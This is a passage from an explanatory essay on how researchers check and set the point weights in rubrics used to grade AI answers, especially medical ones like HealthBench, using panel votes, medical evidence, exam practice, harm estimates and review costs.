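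The survey of 84 thesis supervisors comes closest to having a panel of people check the weights, because the supervisors chose their own weights. ClinConsensus weights its criteria equally. It based its scoring threshold on physicians' own answers, but the threshold can't show whether any criterion should carry more weight.

None of these projects reports a harm check.

### Comparing the points with a panel's votes

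*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, written mostly by researchers at the data company Snorkel AI, turns the panel check into a calculation. It starts from the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether a criterion is essential. If $n_e$ of the $N$ members say yes, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

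The ratio is 1 if everyone on the panel says yes and −1 if nobody does. On a panel of five, three yes votes give 0.2 and four give 0.6. A criterion with a ratio above zero counts as core.

The Snorkel team then ranks the criteria twice, once by this ratio and once by the size of their points, ignoring minus signs. The rank correlation between the two lists is 1 if they have the same order, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

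Suppose five physicians vote on the chest-pain rubric.

| Criterion | Points | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Advises emergency care now | +10 | 5 | 1.0 |
| G. Declares that it is indigestion | −9 | 5 | 1.0 |
| B. Explains warning signs | +5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| C. Covers medical history and medicines | +4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| D. Says what to do while waiting | +4 | 3 | 0.2 |
| E. Has a plain, calm tone | +2 | 0 | −1.0 |
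| F. Is brief | +1 | 0 | −1.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.97, almost perfect, even though these points put Y, the answer without emergency advice, ahead of X. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the criteria, so it would still be 0.97 if A were worth 1,000 points. An author can therefore rank every criterion correctly and still get the trade-offs badly wrong.

Failure score retention, the largest share of the points that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion, is meant to catch this. The exact formula is

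$$\text{FSR} = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{core}} \left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

If A is the only core criterion, retention is 1 − 10/35, or 0.71. The usual scoring formula gives 0.62. The difference arises because avoiding G counts here as another 9 points earned, which raises the total from 26 to 35. Akyürek and colleagues calculate the total the same way when they compare categories of criteria in PRBench, since a category may contain only faults.

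With the votes in the table, D is also core, and an answer that fails only D keeps 31/35, or 0.89. Retention is the highest of these values, so it always depends on the core criterion worth the fewest points. One minor item that a panel calls essential can raise it, however many points the author gives the ambulance criterion.

### Sixty rubrics and a panel without people

The Snorkel team applied these measures to 60 rubrics written by people. Half came from GDPval, which tests AI systems on tasks from many occupations, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests them on tasks done by typing commands into a computer.

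The correlation between the points and the panel's votes averaged 0.195 across 48 rubrics. The average omits the other 12 because the panel rated every criterion within each the same, leaving nothing to rank. In 10 of the 48, the correlation was negative, meaning that the panel tended to consider the criteria with more points less essential.

The "expert panel" described in the paper's abstract consisted entirely of personas played by GPT-5.5. For each task, the model generated five specialists, each described in one line, and then voted as all five. For example, a task about ambulance crews and heart attacks got a medical director, a paramedic who reviews cardiac cases, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor.

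So in ten rubrics, the human authors' points conflicted with GPT-5.5's judgments of what was essential. The authors may have been careless, or they may have known something about the work that GPT-5.5 didn't. We can't tell which from the votes, and five votes from one model are much weaker evidence than five from separate people, because the model's misconceptions carry over to every role. The team got similar results when it repeated some of its tests for faulty wording in criteria with two Claude models and a Gemini model, but it didn't repeat the comparison with the weights.

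The ten negative correlations may reflect chance rather than authors who had their priorities reversed. The rubrics had about 14 criteria on average, judging from how many the team added when it duplicated half of them. On a list that short, chance typically moves a rank correlation by about 0.28 in either direction. If the true correlation between points and votes were 0.195 for every rubric, about 11 of the 48 would still come out negative. The low average is a more secure finding, and it suggests that authors' points and GPT-5.5's votes are only weakly related on most rubrics.

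Some of that gap is probably legitimate, because a vote doesn't measure how much a criterion matters. All five specialists might call both the ambulance and the right file name essential, and both would get a ratio of 1.

Retention averaged 0.95, meaning that an answer can fail something essential and keep 95% of the points. The figure is this high mostly because the rubrics are long. On a rubric with 14 equally weighted core criteria, an answer that fails one of them keeps 13/14 of the points, or 0.93.

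### Faults that careful reading misses

The team also deliberately damaged 35 of the rubrics, using a program that shifted weight from core criteria to the others without changing any wording. The column headings show how much of the total weight the program was set to move, but it sometimes moved less to keep every criterion above zero.

| Measure | Original | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
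| Rank correlation | 0.19 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Core criteria's share of the weight | 72% | 47% | 25% | 8% |
| Failure score retention | 0.956 | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

The rank correlation drops at once and then hardly changes, so it can show that the order is wrong but not how much weight is in the wrong place. The core criteria's share is more useful because it keeps falling as more weight moves. Neither measure shows that the panel was right about what is core, because the team used the same votes to choose which criteria lost weight and to measure the loss.

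The team has 17 other measures of quality, such as whether criteria are relevant to the task or repeat one another. Sixteen of them didn't change when the rubrics were damaged, which is unsurprising because nearly all of them depend only on the wording. An expert who checks that each criterion is accurate and relevant, as PRBench's independent experts did, would therefore approve the damaged rubrics as readily as the originals.

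*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* also describes a check that needs no panel. The reviewer imagines one answer that does what the user asked and one that misses a major requirement, then compares their scores. In its example, a user asks for a memo recommending whether to freeze a project for outside review. A bad rubric gives 5 points each for the right file name, an error figure and clear headings, but 1 point for the recommendation. A memo that gets everything right except the recommendation still scores 15/16, or 0.94. A better rubric gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the error figure and 1 for the file name, so the same memo scores 4/9, or 0.44.

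X and Y are such a pair. A physician who had scored them before finishing the chest-pain rubric would have seen the problem within a few minutes.

### Deriving criteria from medical evidence

A panel replaces one person's judgment with several people's, but some researchers would rather rely less on judgment. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), from a Beijing hospital and the technology company Ant Group, complain in *GAPS* that people write and weight HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale for why one element is prioritized over another". Their own benchmark has 92 questions about lung cancer with 1,691 criteria, all generated by a program from published evidence.

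The program starts with an American treatment guideline and collects the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one further layer. For each question, a language model then follows the steps of a person who writes guidelines:

1. It specifies which patients the question is about, which treatment, what the alternative is and which outcomes matter.
2. It searches the guideline first, then reviews that pool many studies, then randomized trials, and finally weaker kinds of study.
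3. If it finds too little, it loosens the search, for example by including a wider group of patients.
4. It summarizes the findings and notes how certain they are, using GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence.
5. It extracts the criteria and sorts them into levels.

Each item an answer should contain is a must-have, a should-have or a nice-to-have. Faults range from irrelevant remarks to critical errors, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take. A single critical error sets the score to zero, like the veto on false reassurance in the chest-pain example.

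This makes it possible to trace a criterion to a source, which HealthBench's format doesn't require. It helps much less in tracing the weights. Chen and colleagues give each level a weight but show the weights only as symbols in a formula. They state that penalties increase with severity, but not by how much or why. Their complaint about HealthBench therefore applies to their own weights too.

The missing numbers matter because only about 36% of the positive criteria are must-haves, so together they carry most of the points only if each is worth at least 1.8 times as much as one of the others. Five senior clinicians agreed with the automated grading 90% of the time, but they were judging whether answers met the criteria, so their agreement doesn't support the weights either.

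A more general objection to letting evidence decide what counts is also that strong evidence makes a statement more certain, not more important to the patient. A large trial could prove that a drug shortens a cold by half a day. No trial will ever randomly assign people with signs of a heart attack to stay at home, yet the advice to call an ambulance matters far more. GRADE itself keeps the quality of the evidence separate from the strength of a recommendation. Chen and colleagues use the evidence mainly to find and justify criteria, so the objection applies less to their method than to converting evidence grades directly into points.

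Evidence is also lacking where judgment is hardest. One of their example questions is how to manage a suspicious spot on the lung in the second trimester of pregnancy, a case no guideline covers. They deliberately include some questions like this, and a person or a model still has to decide what matters most in answering them.

### How medical schools set points

Medical and veterinary schools have long used checklists with points to mark their students, and some document how they chose the point values. *Development of a checklist for evaluating psychiatric reports* describes a German list of 36 items for marking the reports that students write after interviewing a patient. Clinicians divided 50 points among the items in a Delphi process, and a working group settled the final values. 24 items got one point, ten got two, and two got three.

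After a long discussion about priorities, the group decided to give half of the points to the mental state examination, because it contributes most to a correct diagnosis. But that part has 18 of the 36 items, so the group gave it no more weight than it would have had if every item counted equally.

Within that part, recording whether the patient is suicidal earns 2 points, the same as recording whether the patient is oriented (aware of who and where they are). Recording whether the patient is a danger to others earns 1 point, as does recording their profession. A student who forgot to mention suicidality could still score 96%. These points may suit the list's purpose, which is to test how well students document an interview, but they would be dangerous in a rubric for an AI system that advises people in a crisis.

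Unlike most rubric developers, the psychiatrists compared their scores with an outside standard, an overall school mark that independent experts gave the same reports. The correlation was 0.62. This supports the checklist as a whole but doesn't show that the weights helped, because the study gives no correlation for a simple count of the items. With weights of only 1 to 3, a simple count might have done just as well.

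*Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills* comes from a veterinary school in Hanover, where students go from station to station and perform tasks such as suturing a wound. Staff members each rate every step before hearing their colleagues' opinions, then agree on 1, 2 or 3 points for it. The school also reviews a checklist again whenever another of its clinics starts to use it, whereas a benchmark that its developer publishes once and never revises gets no further review.

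The school adds a point for difficult steps, such as choosing the right thread. This makes sense if the aim is to reward skill, but someone reading the checklist can't tell whether a 3 marks a very important step or a moderately important one that students find difficult.

Students must score at least 60% at every station, so a good result at one can't make up for a failure at another. Within a station, however, points from other steps can make up for a failed step. If a suturing checklist had 20 points, a student who broke the rules on sterility would lose 3 and could still pass with 85%.

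Licensing exams, which people must pass to practise a profession, often base their weights on a practice analysis. The examiners survey people who do the job, typically asking how often they perform each task and how serious a mistake would be, and use the answers to decide how much of the exam each topic gets. As *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* points out, these weights also come from expert judgment. But the judgment comes from many practitioners answering questions about their own work, which they know better than they know what a 7 on a ten-point scale means.

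The method would suit rubrics that apply the same criteria to every question, such as WHBench's. It needs more care for a rubric about one conversation. People may rarely ask a chatbot about chest pain, but once someone has, only the seriousness of a mistake should count.

### Tying points to harm

For a few criteria, researchers could estimate the harm from existing studies. Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation asks a chatbot about treatment. One criterion requires the answer to recommend discussing warfarin with a doctor, and another requires a warning about the signs of bleeding.

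Suppose also that patients like this one have a 5% risk of stroke each year and all follow the chatbot's advice. Since warfarin prevented about 68% of strokes in trials, leaving out the recommendation causes 3.4 extra strokes a year per 100 patients. If the warning would prevent a quarter of the 1.3 major bleeds a year per 100 patients on warfarin, leaving it out causes about 0.3 extra bleeds. With the Japanese patients' weights, a disabling stroke counts 2.6 times as much as a major bleed. Treating every stroke as disabling, the recommendation should then count about 27 times as much as the warning:

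$$\frac{3.4 \times 2.6}{0.325 \times 1} \approx 27$$

A scale from 1 to 10 can't express such a ratio, because if the recommendation gets 10 points, the warning should get less than half a point.

The calculation depends on how likely the harm is, how bad patients consider it, and how much the answer changes what they do. Medical research can often provide estimates of the first two. The third is the weakest here because it rests on two invented assumptions, that everyone follows the advice and that a warning prevents a quarter of bleeds. If only one patient in ten acted on the recommendation, the ratio would fall below 3.

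Researchers could measure this third ingredient by showing one group an answer that meets the criterion and another group the same answer without that part, then recording what each group would do. If 50% of readers would call an ambulance after one version and 60% after the other, about 380 readers per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Measuring the harm itself is much harder, because detecting a rise in serious harm from 2% to 3% would require about 3,800 people per version, and withholding emergency advice from half the participants would be unethical.

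Nobody could run an experiment for each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. But many of them belong to a few families, such as emergency referrals, warnings about drugs and advice to see a doctor. An experiment on each family could show whether its typical point values are roughly right or off by a factor of ten.

Harm can't be the only standard for setting weights, either. A frightened patient would want a calm tone even if it prevented no injuries, but weights based purely on harm would then give it no points.

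### What a review would cost

A developer could begin with checks that take very little effort. Once someone has marked the essential criteria on each rubric, a program can calculate how much of the score an answer keeps after failing one of them. It can also list every rubric on which the minor criteria together outweigh an essential one.

It would be risky to skip the marking and just ask a language model whether a rubric looks sound. The Snorkel team showed Claude Opus 4.8 a mixture of intact and damaged rubrics and asked it to name the fault, if there was one. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the intact rubrics as intact. A developer who relied on it would spend most of the review looking for faults that don't exist. The model also couldn't report bad weights, because they weren't among the eight faults it could choose from.

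Asking people is the expensive part. To get independent judgments, the developer has to hide the original points and ask each reviewer to assign new ones, preferably by swing weighting. If reviewers agreed as closely as the specialists who weighted the MRI score, the average of five reviewers' points would have a reliability of 0.88.

The cost depends mainly on how many rubrics the reviewers check. Suppose a physician charges $150 an hour and needs two minutes to read a conversation and 20 seconds to weight each of its 11 criteria. Each conversation would take just under six minutes and cost about $14. By comparison, writing LexRubric's rubrics cost $44 to $74 per question for each lawyer.

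| Conversations reviewed | Hours for five physicians | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 in HealthBench | 2,360 | $354,000 |
| Random sample of 300 | 142 | $21,000 |

The most important question is how often the reviewers' weights would change which of two real answers scores higher, and the sample would provide an estimate. If they changed the result in 20% of the sampled conversations, the figure for the whole benchmark would probably be between 15% and 25%.

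The physicians would then need to discuss the conversations where the order changed. If it changed in 20% of them, there would be 60 to discuss, and at 15 minutes each, the five physicians' discussions would add 75 physician-hours and about $11,000. Some of the changes will be mistakes, like the two conflicting numbers for stopping a medication, and the developer can correct those. Where the reviewers still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, the developer can publish both sets of points.
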